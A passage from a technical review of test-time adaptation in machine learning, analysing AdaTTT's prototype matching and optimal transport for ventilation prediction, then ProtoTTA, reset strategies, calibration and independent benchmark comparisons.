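L_proto = ‖z − p_a‖²,

L_reg = Σ_j (n_j/n − 1/4)².

Here p_a is the prototype assigned to z, and n_j is the number of the n source examples assigned to prototype j. The first term brings embeddings and prototypes together. The second is a balancing term meant to keep the embeddings from all gathering at one prototype. It is lowest when each prototype has a quarter of the examples.

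The balancing term in the printed formula counts examples. A tiny change in an embedding does not change the count, so the term has no useful gradient unless the program uses a smoother version, which Lu and Nemati do not describe. Raising the term's weight tenfold changed AUC by no more than 0.06 points.

Equal shares also mean that the prototypes cannot stand for the two outcomes. If 5.2% of the examples are positive and one prototype attracts all of them, they still make up only about a fifth of that prototype's quarter of the data. The prototypes must describe four broad kinds of patient. Lu and Nemati call this structure clinically meaningful but do not say what kinds of patient these are. Such claims often go untested in medical imaging too. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 core studies that use prototypes. Of these, 26 offer explicit explanations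 based on parts of images or on earlier cases, and only four check whether those explanations are faithful to the model.

### Optimal transport and the noisy copies

Optimal transport is a way to match one group of points with another at the lowest total cost. Suppose there are k embeddings z_i and k prototypes p_j, and each carries a weight of 1/k. A transport plan specifies how much weight, γ_ij, goes from embedding i to prototype j. Each embedding must send out all its weight and each prototype must receive its full share. The best plan minimises

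Σ_ij γ_ij ‖z_i − p_j‖².

If two embeddings lie at 4 and 9 on a line and two prototypes lie at 0 and 10, the best plan matches 4 to 0 and 9 to 10, giving a mean squared distance of ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. The opposite matching gives 58.5.

A single patient has only one embedding. Ordinary transport would have to spread it equally over all the prototypes, whether or not they resemble the patient. Partial optimal transport relaxes this by moving only some of the weight. Lu and Nemati want the same flexibility but keep the ordinary version, and make up the numbers with noisy copies of the embedding:

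1. Replace some of the patient's values and compute the embedding z.
2. Make k − 1 = 3 copies of z and add random noise to each. In every dimension, the noise has the same variance as the four prototypes.
3. Find a transport plan between the four points and the four prototypes. The Sinkhorn algorithm does this quickly by accepting a slightly more spread-out plan.
4. Take a gradient step on the encoder to lower the reconstruction losses plus the transport cost.
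5. Repeat until there have been five steps, updating the replacement probabilities each time.
6. Compute the risk with the original risk head, then restore the encoder's original weights.

The model is reset after every input, so nothing carries over to the next patient, or even to the same patient's next hour. One gradient step took 0.29 seconds, which works out to about 1.5 seconds per prediction.

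### Where the transport term pulls an embedding

The transport term does not necessarily pull a patient toward the most similar prototype. This follows from the published formulas, although Lu and Nemati do not derive it. Write the four points as z + e_i, where e_i is the noise and is zero for the original embedding. Their squared distances to the prototypes are

‖z + e_i − p_j‖² = ‖z + e_i‖² + ‖p_j‖² − 2 z·p_j − 2 e_i·p_j.

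The first term depends only on the point, and the next two depend only on the prototype. Because the total weight on each point and each prototype is fixed, these three terms add up to the same total under any plan. Only the last term can differ between plans, and it does not contain z, so the choice of plan depends on the noise and the prototypes but not on the patient.

If all weights are equal and the copies move along with the original, the gradient of the transport cost with respect to z is

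Σ_ij γ_ij · 2(z + e_i − p_j) = 2(z + ē − p̄),

where ē is the average noise of the four points and p̄ is the average of the four prototypes. Every patient is pulled toward the same place, the centre of all the prototypes, apart from a random offset.

The program may instead treat the copies as fixed points. Then only the original embedding contributes, and the gradient is

2 Σ_j γ_1j (z − p_j),

where γ_1j is the weight that the original sends to prototype j. This pulls the patient toward the prototypes matched with the original. But if the program makes fresh copies around z at every step, the noise still decides which prototypes those are. Lu and Nemati specify neither the weights nor whether gradients pass through the copies, so their description leaves both cases open.

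A one-dimensional example shows the difference. The prototypes are at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the patient is at 2.8, and the noisy copies are at 1.8, 3.3 and 4.8. The optimal plan matches points in order: 1.8 goes to −3, 2.8 to −1, 3.3 to 1 and 4.8 to 3. The patient is therefore matched with −1, although the prototype at 3 is only 0.2 away. A patient at −5 with the same noise would also be matched with −1. Moving and fixed copies both pull the patient at 2.8 away from the prototype it resembles. With moving copies, the gradient on the embedding is 6.35 and the pull is toward the centre, near 0. With fixed copies, the gradient is 1.9 and the pull is toward −1.

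A pull toward the centre could still be useful. If every embedding at a new hospital has shifted by the same amount, moving each one a tenth of the way toward the centre reduces both that shift and the differences between patients by a tenth. With a linear risk head, the patients would stay in the same order, so the AUC would not change. The order can change in practice because the adaptation steps alter the encoder's weights, which moves patients by different amounts, and because the risk head is a small network, not a linear function. But the transport term contains no information about which patients should rank higher.

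### Accuracy at the three sites

Lu and Nemati give AUC as a percentage, so 84.01 means 0.8401. Their comparison includes three variants of test-time training. TTT++ also matches the average and spread of the embeddings to stored source values, ClusT3 uses cluster codes, and NC-TTT uses an auxiliary task based on added noise.

| Method | Site A | Site B | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 84.01 | 83.75 | 75.28 |
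| T3A | 82.50 | 83.10 | 76.10 |
| Tent | 82.19 | 83.06 | 74.34 |
| SAR | 84.30 | 83.20 | 75.72 |
| CoTTA | 83.12 | 83.81 | 76.60 |
| Test-time training | 82.55 | 82.81 | 76.45 |
| TTT++ | 82.50 | 82.85 | 76.24 |
| ClusT3 | 82.36 | 81.99 | 74.41 |
| NC-TTT | 82.32 | 83.62 | 75.27 |
| AdaTTT, chosen masking only | 84.61 | 83.98 | 76.84 |
| AdaTTT, prototype matching only | 84.54 | 83.84 | 76.79 |
| AdaTTT, both | 85.02 | 84.10 | 77.17 |

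AdaTTT has the highest AUC at every site, with gains of 1.01, 0.35 and 1.89 points over the unadapted model. Surprisingly, seven of the eight existing methods scored below the unadapted model at each of Sites A and B. The exception was SAR at one site and CoTTA at the other. On MIMIC-IV, where the unadapted model had the most performance to recover, five of the eight improved on it.

The test conditions may have put some of these methods at a disadvantage. All gradient-based methods took five steps and then returned to the original weights, whereas CoTTA is mainly designed to keep learning over a long stream. Methods that rely on batch statistics had to take them from a buffer of recent patients. However, Lu and Nemati gave every method the same encoder and tuning budget.

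The unadapted model scored 8.7 points lower at MIMIC-IV than at Site A, and AdaTTT recovered only 1.9 of those points. Local labels helped Vent.io far more, raising its AUC from 0.73 to 0.873. Lam and colleagues had set 0.85 as the lowest acceptable AUC, and they reached it with a quarter of the MIMIC-IV training data. AdaTTT's AUC of 0.772 is well below that threshold. The two studies scored their models under different rules, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

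Lu and Nemati also show one patient from Site A whose predicted risk rose as intubation approached, and they attribute the rise to adaptation. But a working model without adaptation should also predict a rising risk, because the patient's measurements get worse.

### What the prototypes add

Adding prototype matching to the chosen masking raised AUC by 0.41 points at Site A, 0.12 at Site B and 0.33 on MIMIC-IV. Matching alone improved on the unadapted model by 0.53, 0.09 and 1.51 points respectively, slightly less than masking alone at each site.

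The choice of values to mask mattered more. When Lu and Nemati masked values at random instead, AUC fell to 82.45, 82.60 and 74.21, below the unadapted model at all three sites. If this version kept the prototypes, as the description suggests, they did not prevent the drop. This version also scored lower than the ordinary test-time training in the table, which masks at random and has no prototypes. The largest difference was 2.2 points, on MIMIC-IV.

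Two other results suggest that the exact prototypes matter little. Raising the weight of the transport term from 0.1 to 1 changed AUC by at most 0.04 points. Using more prototypes raised AUC only slightly at Site B and on MIMIC-IV, and barely at all at Site A. Both results are consistent with the term mainly pulling embeddings toward a common centre, but they do not prove it.

Lu and Nemati then tested whether the prototypes have to be learned together with the network. As an alternative, they took the finished encoder, grouped the source embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering method, and used the cluster averages:

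| Version | Prototypes | Site A | Site B | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdaTTT | Learned | 85.02 | 84.10 | 77.17 |
| Full AdaTTT | k-means | 84.57 | 84.05 | 76.85 |
| Matching only | Learned | 84.54 | 83.84 | 76.79 |
| Matching only | k-means | 84.35 | 83.69 | 77.05 |

Learned prototypes were better than k-means prototypes in five of the six comparisons, though the paper concludes that they are consistently better. In the sixth, on MIMIC-IV with matching used alone, the k-means prototypes were 0.26 points better.

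### Stated risks

The Brier score of the unadapted model was 0.089 at Site A, 0.089 at Site B and 0.111 on MIMIC-IV. AdaTTT lowered it to 0.086, 0.085 and 0.106. Matching alone did not improve it (0.089, 0.089 and 0.112). The standard errors printed for AdaTTT, 0.02 to 0.04, are larger than any of these differences. Those errors may be in different units, because AUC varied by less than 0.001 over the same runs.

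A baseline model that gives every patient the average risk would score better than AdaTTT at all three sites. Its scores, calculated from the share of ventilated stays, would be 0.053, 0.052 and 0.104. If the published scores count every hour separately, the share of positive cases is probably lower, and the baseline would do even better.

AdaTTT clearly ranks patients by risk, since its AUC at Site A is 0.85. Its predicted risks must therefore be badly scaled, so a doctor should not read a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance of ventilation. The constant forecast has an advantage here because it uses the local outcome rate, which a hospital without labels would not know. At Site A, though, the rate in the development data was almost the same.

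### How certain are the gains?

The standard errors of the AUC values, 0.02 to 0.12 points, are based on 20 repeated runs on the same patients. They measure variation from the random masking and noise, but not how AUC would change with another group of patients from the same hospital. They can therefore make even a gain of 0.35 points look more secure than it is.

The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates that second kind of error. For an AUC of A, with m positive and n negative cases, it gives

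SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (mn).

At Site A, A is 0.84, m is 104 and n is 1,731. If each stay counts once, the standard error is about 2.5 points there, 2.1 at Site B and 1.9 on MIMIC-IV. Scoring every hour would add many more cases, but they would add much less information than the same number of independent cases because hours from the same patient are so alike.

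These errors are too large for judging the gain itself, because both versions of the model scored the same patients. A sample that happens to be easy raises both AUCs. If r is the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of their difference is about

SE · √(2(1 − r)).

The gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold, only if the correlation r is above 0.87 on MIMIC-IV, 0.98 at Site A and 0.996 at Site B. Five small gradient steps probably leave most scores nearly unchanged, so a correlation above 0.9 is plausible. If so, the gain on MIMIC-IV is unlikely to be chance. The gain at Site A is uncertain, and the gain at Site B, the only other outside hospital, could easily be zero. Lu and Nemati could settle this by drawing many random samples of patients and computing the difference in AUC for each.

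### What the theory covers

Lu and Nemati motivate their design with a bound on the error of the main task. Let Y_m be the ventilation label and Y_s the answer to the auxiliary task. The quantity H(Y_m | Y_s) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about ventilation once the auxiliary answer is known. They assume that Y_s is related to Y_m only through the embedding Z. The embedding must then be at least as informative about ventilation as the auxiliary answer is, and they derive

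h⁻¹(H(Y_m | Y_s)) ≤ error ≤ ½ H(Y_m | Y_s),

where h is the entropy of a two-way choice and h⁻¹ is its inverse for probabilities up to one half. The practical lesson is that the auxiliary task should have as much to do with ventilation as possible, which is why AdaTTT masks the most relevant values.

However, the error in this bound is the lowest that any classifier could reach from the embedding. AdaTTT keeps the risk head it learned at Site A. An adapted encoder could preserve all the information about ventilation but arrange it so that this head makes wrong predictions, and the bound would still hold.

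The upper bound is also loose for rare outcomes. When 5.7% of cases are positive and the auxiliary task is uninformative, the bound is an error of 15.7%, whereas predicting "no ventilation" for every patient gives an error of only 5.7%. The auxiliary answer would have to remove almost two thirds of the uncertainty to bring the bound below 5.7%.

The lower bound also needs the assumption that the embedding and the auxiliary answer are equally informative. Without it, the bound can be false. Suppose half of patients will need a ventilator, the auxiliary answer is a coin toss, and the embedding identifies every patient who will need one. H(Y_m | Y_s) is then one bit, so the lower bound puts the minimum error at 50% or more, although the true minimum is zero.

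### Running the model without resets

Lu and Nemati also tested a version in which the model takes one gradient step on each new input and never returns to its original weights, so the changes accumulate. At Site B and on MIMIC-IV, the AUC over all patients seen so far rose at first, reaching 80.27 on MIMIC-IV, about three points higher than with resets. It then gradually declined as more patients arrived.

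They attribute the rise to useful short-term adaptation and the decline to accumulated noise, which draws the model away from what it originally learned. That may be right, but the peak is weak evidence that the early adaptation helped. They do not give the number of patients at the peak. If it were 200, for instance, only about 24 would be positive, and the standard error would be around six points. The highest point of such a curve is often due to chance, and the curve will then fall even if the model stays the same.

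The running AUC also compares scores from different versions of the model. If the updates slowly raise everyone's predicted risk, a healthy patient who arrives late can get a higher score than a very sick patient who arrived early. This lowers the AUC even if each version ranks its own patients well. Plotting the unadapted model's AUC over the same patients would help separate a change in the patients from a change in the model. Score drift from either source would be a problem for a hospital that uses one fixed alarm threshold.

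### Stated limits

Lu and Nemati acknowledge that AdaTTT may fail under strong concept shift, such as a change in clinical practice. They also note that it takes extra computing time and may be biased against groups with few patients in the data. They describe it as a research prototype and say any real use would require prospective evaluation, monitoring and regulatory review. All their tests used past records. In the conclusion, they mention similar results for acute kidney injury and death in hospital but give no figures.

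### Other clinical tests

Evidence from other clinical data is mixed. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) compared 16 adaptation methods with an unadapted baseline. T3A was the only method based on prototypes. For the first of two tasks, recognising tumours in lymph-node tissue, they trained five kinds of network on one collection and adapted them separately to each of five hospital centres, using 15,000 small tissue images per centre. In the second task, networks trained on one collection of bowel tissue sorted images from another collection into nine types.

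Averaged over both tasks, T3A lowered AUC by 0.134 and raised the expected calibration error by 0.199. No other method lowered AUC by more than 0.039 or raised it by more than 0.001. T3A replaces the classifier's weights with averages of embeddings, which can change the scale of all the scores. That would be enough to ruin calibration but would leave a two-class AUC unchanged, so T3A must also have ranked the images less accurately. Because these figures combine the two tasks, they do not show how much of the loss occurred at the five centres.

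A pathologist might not notice the damage. Heatmaps are a common way to show which parts of an image influenced a network, and T3A left them unchanged because it does not alter the encoder. In 20 of the T3A runs, which Bahumanya and colleagues call silent failures, AUC also stayed within 0.02 of its original value while calibration error rose by more than 0.05.

*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) covers 20 methods for medical image segmentation and seven kinds of images, including X-rays, ultrasound and tissue slides. One of its four groups of methods aligns embeddings. Several methods performed much worse when the images came from very different centres or devices.

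T3A did better when Lee and colleagues tested it on brain recordings, using different patients for training and testing. In the hardest test, networks pretrained on scalp recordings had to identify sleep stages from sensors in the ear. T3A raised balanced accuracy by 4.8, 3.7 and 2.2 points in three networks and lowered it by 0.5 points in the fourth, whereas Tent and SHOT mostly made results worse. But with the largest network, REVE-Large, balanced accuracy rose while Cohen's kappa and the weighted F1 score, which give common sleep stages more influence, both fell by about 0.01. T3A probably made the network better at recognising rare stages and slightly worse at common ones.

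## Does adaptation make predictions more consistent?

Higher accuracy at a hospital does not guarantee that the same patient would get the same answer twice. Researchers often call adapted models more consistent, but they use the word for four different properties:

- Clean-copy agreement: the model gives a degraded input, such as a blurred photograph, the same answer as the clean original.
- View agreement: the model gives the same answer for several altered copies of one input, such as different crops.
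- Order independence: an input gets the same answer whatever inputs came before it.
- Site agreement: two hospitals that started with the same model give the same patient the same answer.

A model can have one of these four properties without the others. Even all four together don't guarantee correct predictions, since a model that labels every patient healthy has them all.

### ProtoTTA

*ProtoTTA* (Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on clean-copy agreement. It adapts networks that classify an input by its similarity to learned parts, called prototypes. The bird classifier in the main experiment has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, each representing a detail such as a red eye. The classifier compares each prototype with regions of the photograph, then scores each species using a learned weighted sum of the similarities.

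The other main experiment uses ProtoLens, which classifies reviews as positive or negative. ProtoLens finds the passage of a review that best matches each prototype, then combines the similarity scores using one weight per prototype (Wei and Zhu, *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, 2024). In one film review, a passage praising the actors had a similarity of 0.73 to a prototype for good acting, which counted toward a positive classification.

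ProtoTTA processes each batch of 128 inputs as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity s between each input and each prototype, and let the classifier assign a pseudo-label.
2. Map each similarity from the range −1 to 1 onto the range 0 to 1, with s̄ = (s + 1)/2. The review model uses an S-shaped curve instead, s̄ = 1/(1 + exp(−5s)).
3. Keep only the inputs whose highest s̄ exceeds a threshold. An optional second filter also removes inputs with uncertain predictions.
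4. For the prototypes of the predicted class, compute the binary entropy H(s̄) = −s̄ ln s̄ − (1 − s̄) ln(1 − s̄).
5. Take one gradient step to lower the loss

L = (1/n) Σ_i c_i Σ_p w_p H(s̄_ip),

where n is the number of inputs kept, c_i is the model's confidence in input i, and w_p is the classifier's weight for prototype p.

The adaptation step changes the normalisation layers and the attention biases, which help determine how strongly each part of an input influences the others. In convolutional networks, it changes some small convolution layers instead of the attention biases. The prototypes stay fixed. Changes carry over from batch to batch until the type of corruption changes, and then the model returns to its original weights.

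Minimising ordinary entropy favours a single prototype, but a bird can match several of its species' prototypes at once. ProtoTTA therefore calculates entropy separately for each similarity. With the linear mapping, s = 0.6 becomes 0.8, with an entropy of 0.50, and s = 0.9 becomes 0.95, with an entropy of 0.20. Entropy is highest at s = 0, so minimising it pushes positive similarities up and negative ones down.

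The push weakens as the similarity s falls toward zero. The slope of H with respect to s has a magnitude of 1.47 at s = 0.9, 0.69 at s = 0.6 and zero at s = 0. Abootorabi and colleagues describe the method as reactivating the correct prototypes that corruption has suppressed, but a prototype whose similarity has dropped to nearly zero gets almost no push of its own. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the loss strengthens matches with the wrong species, and the filter cannot prevent this when a wrong prototype matches strongly.

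Abootorabi and colleagues tested birds under 13 image corruptions at the greatest strength, and reviews under five kinds of typing error at four levels. "Agreement" in this table is the share of inputs that get the same answer as their clean copies:

| Method | Birds, accuracy | Birds, agreement | Reviews, accuracy | Reviews, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.9% | 54.1% | 80.81% | 50.7% |
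| SAR | 52.5% | 57.8% | 77.65% | 51.6% |
| Tent | 54.0% | 46.5% | 80.08% | 50.1% |
| EATA | 58.9% | 66.5% | 80.84% | 50.2% |
| ProtoTTA | 60.1% | 68.7% | 81.33% | 50.8% |

ProtoTTA was more accurate than EATA on all 13 types of corruption in the bird images, though by only 1.2 points on average. On reviews, it gained half a point over the unadapted model. Some of the comparison scores for reviews look unreliable, because Tent and EATA both have 90.6% accuracy when 60% of the words contain keyboard errors but only about 85% when 40% do.

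The filter contributed most to the result on birds, where accuracy fell to 56.3% without it. Training all the model's weights gave 51.9%, no better than the unadapted model. The weights c_i and w_p together added only 0.09 points.

### What the agreement scores mean

Part of ProtoTTA's higher agreement on birds comes from repeating the same errors. The adapted model was right on 60.1% of the corrupted photographs and matched the predictions for the clean versions on 68.7%. If both figures describe the same runs, at least 8.6% of the photographs got the same wrong answer in their clean and corrupted versions.

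Tent's agreement fell although its accuracy rose. Its agreement also varied widely between corruptions, with a standard deviation of 30.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. The clean predictions were right 85.4% of the time, so agreement can differ from accuracy by at most 14.6 points on any corruption. Given Tent's accuracies, the standard deviation could be at most about 25 points. The agreement and accuracy figures may come from different runs.

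The review figures have a bigger problem because they contradict each other. The classifier was right on 91.97% of the clean reviews and 80.81% of the corrupted ones. Its predictions for the clean and corrupted versions must therefore both be right, and so agree, on at least 72.8% of the reviews, but the reported agreement is 50.7%. A mismatch in the order of the two lists of predictions could explain this, since comparing each review with a random other one would give about 50% agreement with two equally common classes. The rise from 50.7% to 50.8% is not evidence of greater consistency.

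Higher accuracy did not always mean higher agreement either. For dog breeds, Abootorabi and colleagues combined the ProtoTTA loss with ordinary entropy minimisation. This version had the highest accuracy, 57.7%, but its agreement was 58.6%, compared with 63.4% for EATA.

Two further measures are based on the prototypes instead of the final answer. The cosine similarity between the prototype activations for the clean and corrupted copies rose from 88.2% to 91.9% on birds. The share of the strongest prototypes' contribution that comes from the true class rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The first measure requires the clean copy, and the second requires the true label. A hospital with a blurred scan has neither, so it cannot use these measures to monitor a deployed model.

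Abootorabi and colleagues also had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, rate the bird classifier's overall reasoning from 1 to 5 on 100 corrupted photographs. They gave it each photograph, the best-matching prototypes and the regions those prototypes matched. The average rating was 3.53 without adaptation, 3.59 for Tent, 3.75 for EATA and 3.78 for ProtoTTA. With 100 photographs and standard deviations of about 1, the 0.03 difference between ProtoTTA and EATA could easily be chance.

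The ratings correlated with the true-class share at 0.53 across all methods and at 0.68 for ProtoTTA alone. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that this share captures the quality of the reasoning. But the ratings and the share both tend to be higher when the predicted species is correct, so the correlation may largely reflect accuracy. ProtoTTA's average rating was 4.62 on the photographs it classified correctly. Abootorabi and colleagues also describe the restored focus as human-aligned, although no people rated the photographs.

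### Agreement between altered views

Other methods directly train the model to make the same prediction for different views of an input. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) lowers the entropy of the average prediction over altered copies of an input, which is low only when the copies get the same confident answer. Test-Time Prototype Shifting later used the same objective, but MEMO's gradient step changes all the network's weights. MEMO then classifies the original input with the adapted model and restores the source weights before the next input.

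Making a model's predictions agree across different views of a corrupted image does not ensure that they match its prediction for the clean image. All crops of a blurred photograph are blurred, so the model can give them the same answer and still give the sharp original a different one. In the bird tests, MEMO raised agreement with the clean predictions only from 54.1% to 54.4%.

A model's predictions for altered views of an image can also differ from its prediction for the original. Test-time prompt tuning lowers the entropy of the average prediction over views but predicts from the original image. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) links this mismatch to poor calibration. A revised objective that accounts for the mismatch improved calibration while keeping accuracy competitive.

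### Who came before

Without a reset, each input changes the model that classifies later ones. Suppose a model computes a patient's risk as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = b + x,

where x summarises the patient's measurements and b is the only number that adapts. With a learning rate of 0.1, an entropy step changes b by 0.1 · z · P(1 − P).

If b starts at 0, the model gives a patient with x = 0.2 a risk of 55%. Twenty low-risk patients with x = −1 follow, and each lowers b a little, until it reaches about −0.42. The model then gives a second patient with x = 0.2 a risk of 45%. If the twenty patients had been high-risk, with x = 1, it would have given the second patient a risk of 65%.

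Researchers usually test the effect of input order by shuffling the inputs and comparing average accuracy, which changes little. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* reports that TTAC's error on CIFAR-10-C averaged 10.18% over ten orders, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. Huang and colleagues found that PTA's average accuracy varied by less than 0.15 points over three orders.

These averages can hide many changes in individual answers. Two runs with 10% error each could disagree on up to 20% of the images if they made their mistakes on different ones. *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2024) counts such changes by running the same images through successive versions of an adapting model. The counts fluctuated severely as the environment changed. Averages can also hide changes within one image when a model labels every pixel. *Should This Case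 Be Adapted?* (2026) reports that adaptation can raise the average overlap with the true regions while introducing errors in regions that were previously correct.

Accuracy can also depend on an input's position in the stream. *Covariance-aware Scoring* (2026) reports accuracy for a method that gradually collects statistics from local images. On flowers, accuracy rose from 61.8% in the first tenth of the stream to 73.2% in the second. On textures, it varied between 51% and 62% with no clear trend, so some of the variation probably comes from which images fall in each tenth.

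Random shuffling is also a mild test, because real inputs often arrive in groups. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compares streams that put easy or hard images first, with difficulty measured by the unadapted model's uncertainty. On food photographs, ECALP, which links stored images in a graph, had 87.3% accuracy with the easy images first and 85.7% with the hard ones first. For three other methods, the difference was about 0.3 points or less. An unadapted model has the same accuracy in every order. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) includes streams sorted by class and batches that contain only one class.

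### What a reset restores and what it gives up

Restoring the source weights before every input removes the dependence on order. In the example above, both patients would get 55%. MEMO and AdaTTT work this way, so any remaining difference between their predictions for identical inputs comes from the random alterations they make.

Resetting the model after every batch, or less often, removes only part of a score's dependence on other patients. Tent computes fresh normalisation statistics from each batch, so even if it resets after every batch, a patient's score depends on the other patients in that batch. If a model resets every 1,000 batches, two patients with identical data can get different scores, whether they are scored between the same two resets or on either side of one.

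Resets also prevent errors from building up. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* tracks prompt tuning on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that fool classifiers. Without resets, accuracy was 50.6% over the first 500 images, fell below 10% within 2,500 images, and was 3.3% at the end.

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) measured how periodic resets affect accuracy on long streams of gradually changing corruptions. They used a version of EATA without its protection for important weights. Resetting every 1,000 batches raised accuracy from 43.2% to 49.5% on the easiest streams and from 0.3% to 9.8% on the hardest.

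Yet about 40% of the resets on the hardest streams lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points over the next ten batches. The other 60% raised it by 4.3 points. On average, a reset lowered accuracy by about two points at first, though resets helped greatly over the whole stream. After a drop, the model took an average of 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the time between resets.

To reduce this loss, Lim and colleagues reset the model only when its predictions are unusually concentrated on a few classes, and restore mainly the layers near the output. This raised accuracy on the hardest streams to 17.1%. About 38% of these resets still lowered accuracy, but only by 2.5 points on average.

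CoTTA and GOLD train the adapting model, the student, to agree with a teacher that averages the student's past weights. If each update keeps a fraction β of the old average, the source weights' direct share after n updates is βⁿ. With the usual β of 0.999, this share is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000, so the student's errors eventually carry over into the teacher. Another option is a fixed reference model, whose weights don't change during adaptation.

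In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested long-run adaptation by repeating the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C 20 times. With a loss that makes the student's predictions match the teacher's, the student averaged 7.9% accuracy with the moving teacher and 31.3% with a teacher frozen at the source weights, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model. Over a single pass, accuracy with the two teachers differed by only 1.5 points. A frozen teacher limits drift, but the student still changes with each batch, so its predictions depend on the order of the batches.

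Abootorabi and colleagues also ran ProtoTTA without resets and found no decline. Their test covered only 43 batches, about 5,500 photographs with one kind of noise. In Sójka and colleagues' experiments, the decline began after two or three passes through all 15 corruptions.

Resetting the model before every input prevents it from learning across a run of similar inputs. In the ventilation study, the version without resets briefly reached an AUC about three points higher on MIMIC-IV, then declined.

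### The same patient at two hospitals

Claims about consistency across sites usually refer to performance at each site. Lu and Nemati's AUCs and Bao and colleagues' accuracies come from different patients or images at each site, so they cannot show whether the same input would get the same prediction at two sites.

Adaptation without resets tends to make models at different sites agree less, even when it raises accuracy at each site. Two hospitals that install the same T3A model build different prototypes from their own patients, and after a month the same scan could get different answers. AdaTTT should avoid this because it starts from the same weights and stored prototypes for every patient. Identical records would then get the same score at both hospitals, apart from differences caused by random masking and noise. Researchers could measure agreement by running the same patients' data through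 both hospitals' adapted models.

### Confidence after adaptation

Entropy minimisation can make a model more confident without changing any of its answers. With two classes, doubling both scores, which is the same as halving the temperature τ, can raise the leading probability from 73% to 88% and lower the entropy from 0.58 to 0.37. If the model is right on 73% of such inputs, this change makes it overconfident.

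In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Its calibration error rose steadily with continued updates, to about three times its initial level, although the type of noise never changed. An unadapted model's calibration error also fluctuated substantially when they tested it on 15 corruptions in turn.

Adapting with other losses can reduce calibration error. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) replaces entropy with an energy function, which scores how well an input fits the model as a whole. The gradient of this loss lacks the factor that makes entropy minimisation amplify confidence, and calibration error fell as adaptation progressed. Adding source prototypes to EATA also reduced its calibration error in Chung and colleagues' tests.

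Entropy minimisation does not always harm calibration. In the pathology tests by Bahumanya and colleagues, only T3A clearly raised the average calibration error. A model that ranks patients well may still not give usable probabilities, as AdaTTT's Brier scores on intensive-care patients showed.

Nam and colleagues use agreement between views of an input to correct a model's confidence after adaptation. Their method, SICL, copies the input's first-layer features several times and randomly changes the mean and spread of each channel. These statistics mostly reflect style, such as colour and contrast, so the changes should leave the content intact. The initial confidence is the share of copies for which the model predicts the same class as for the original input, such as 85% for 17 of 20 copies.

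SICL reduced calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points compared with conventional calibration methods, without labels or further training. A model that has collapsed onto a few classes can give every copy of an input the same wrong answer, which would make SICL's initial confidence 100%. SICL therefore multiplies this confidence by a second factor meant to lower it when a model is collapsing. Nam and colleagues note that calibration cannot correct wrong answers.

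## How much of the reported robustness holds up under independent testing?

Most results come from researchers testing their own methods, using datasets, starting models and settings they chose themselves. Several other groups with no method to promote have rerun existing methods under common rules. They generally found smaller gains, and the best method often changed with the rules.

An early independent test, *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), used the TTAB benchmark to compare ten methods, including T3A. It found that good settings, such as the learning rate, were very hard to choose because each batch changes the model that processes the next one. Results also varied greatly with the quality of the starting model. Even with the best settings, no method could handle all the common kinds of shift.

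The shifts in TTAB include corruptions, natural shifts, changes in class frequencies and spurious correlations. In a spurious correlation, an irrelevant feature predicts the class in the source data but not in the test data. A model that learned to recognise cows by the grass around them will misclassify a cow on a beach with high confidence, and a method that adapts the model by increasing its confidence will reinforce the error.

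Later benchmarks have confirmed much of this and also tested conditions that TTAB did not emphasise, such as deadlines, small devices and models that link images and text.

### Choosing settings without labels

Zhao and colleagues picked the best settings with the help of the test labels. This shows what a method could achieve at most, but an operator has no such labels. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, asked how seven methods would rank if the settings had to be chosen some other way. For most methods they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, and they compared five rules that need no local labels:

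- Keep the settings with which the adapted model is still most accurate on source data.
- Use the settings that worked best on another benchmark.
- Keep the settings that give the lowest prediction entropy.
- Keep the settings that give the most consistent predictions for altered copies of an image.
- Keep the settings with which embeddings form the densest groups of similar predictions.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C for three of these rules, and for settings chosen with test labels. The unadapted model's accuracy was 18.0%. AdaContrast trains the network to produce similar embeddings for altered copies of an image. RMT does this too, and aligns the embeddings with those of the source model. In these tests, Cygert and colleagues ran RMT without its stored source data.

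| Method | All test labels | 100 test labels | Source accuracy | Another benchmark | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 36.0% | 32.3% | 28.9% | 14.6% | 2.0% |
| AdaContrast | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| RMT | 31.5% | 30.5% | 28.8% | 27.5% | 23.8% |
| Tent | 31.4% | 30.3% | 28.0% | 31.1% | 1.5% |
| SAR | 31.3% | 30.9% | 27.1% | 28.7% | 8.4% |
| MEMO | 25.0% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 23.9% | 22.6% |

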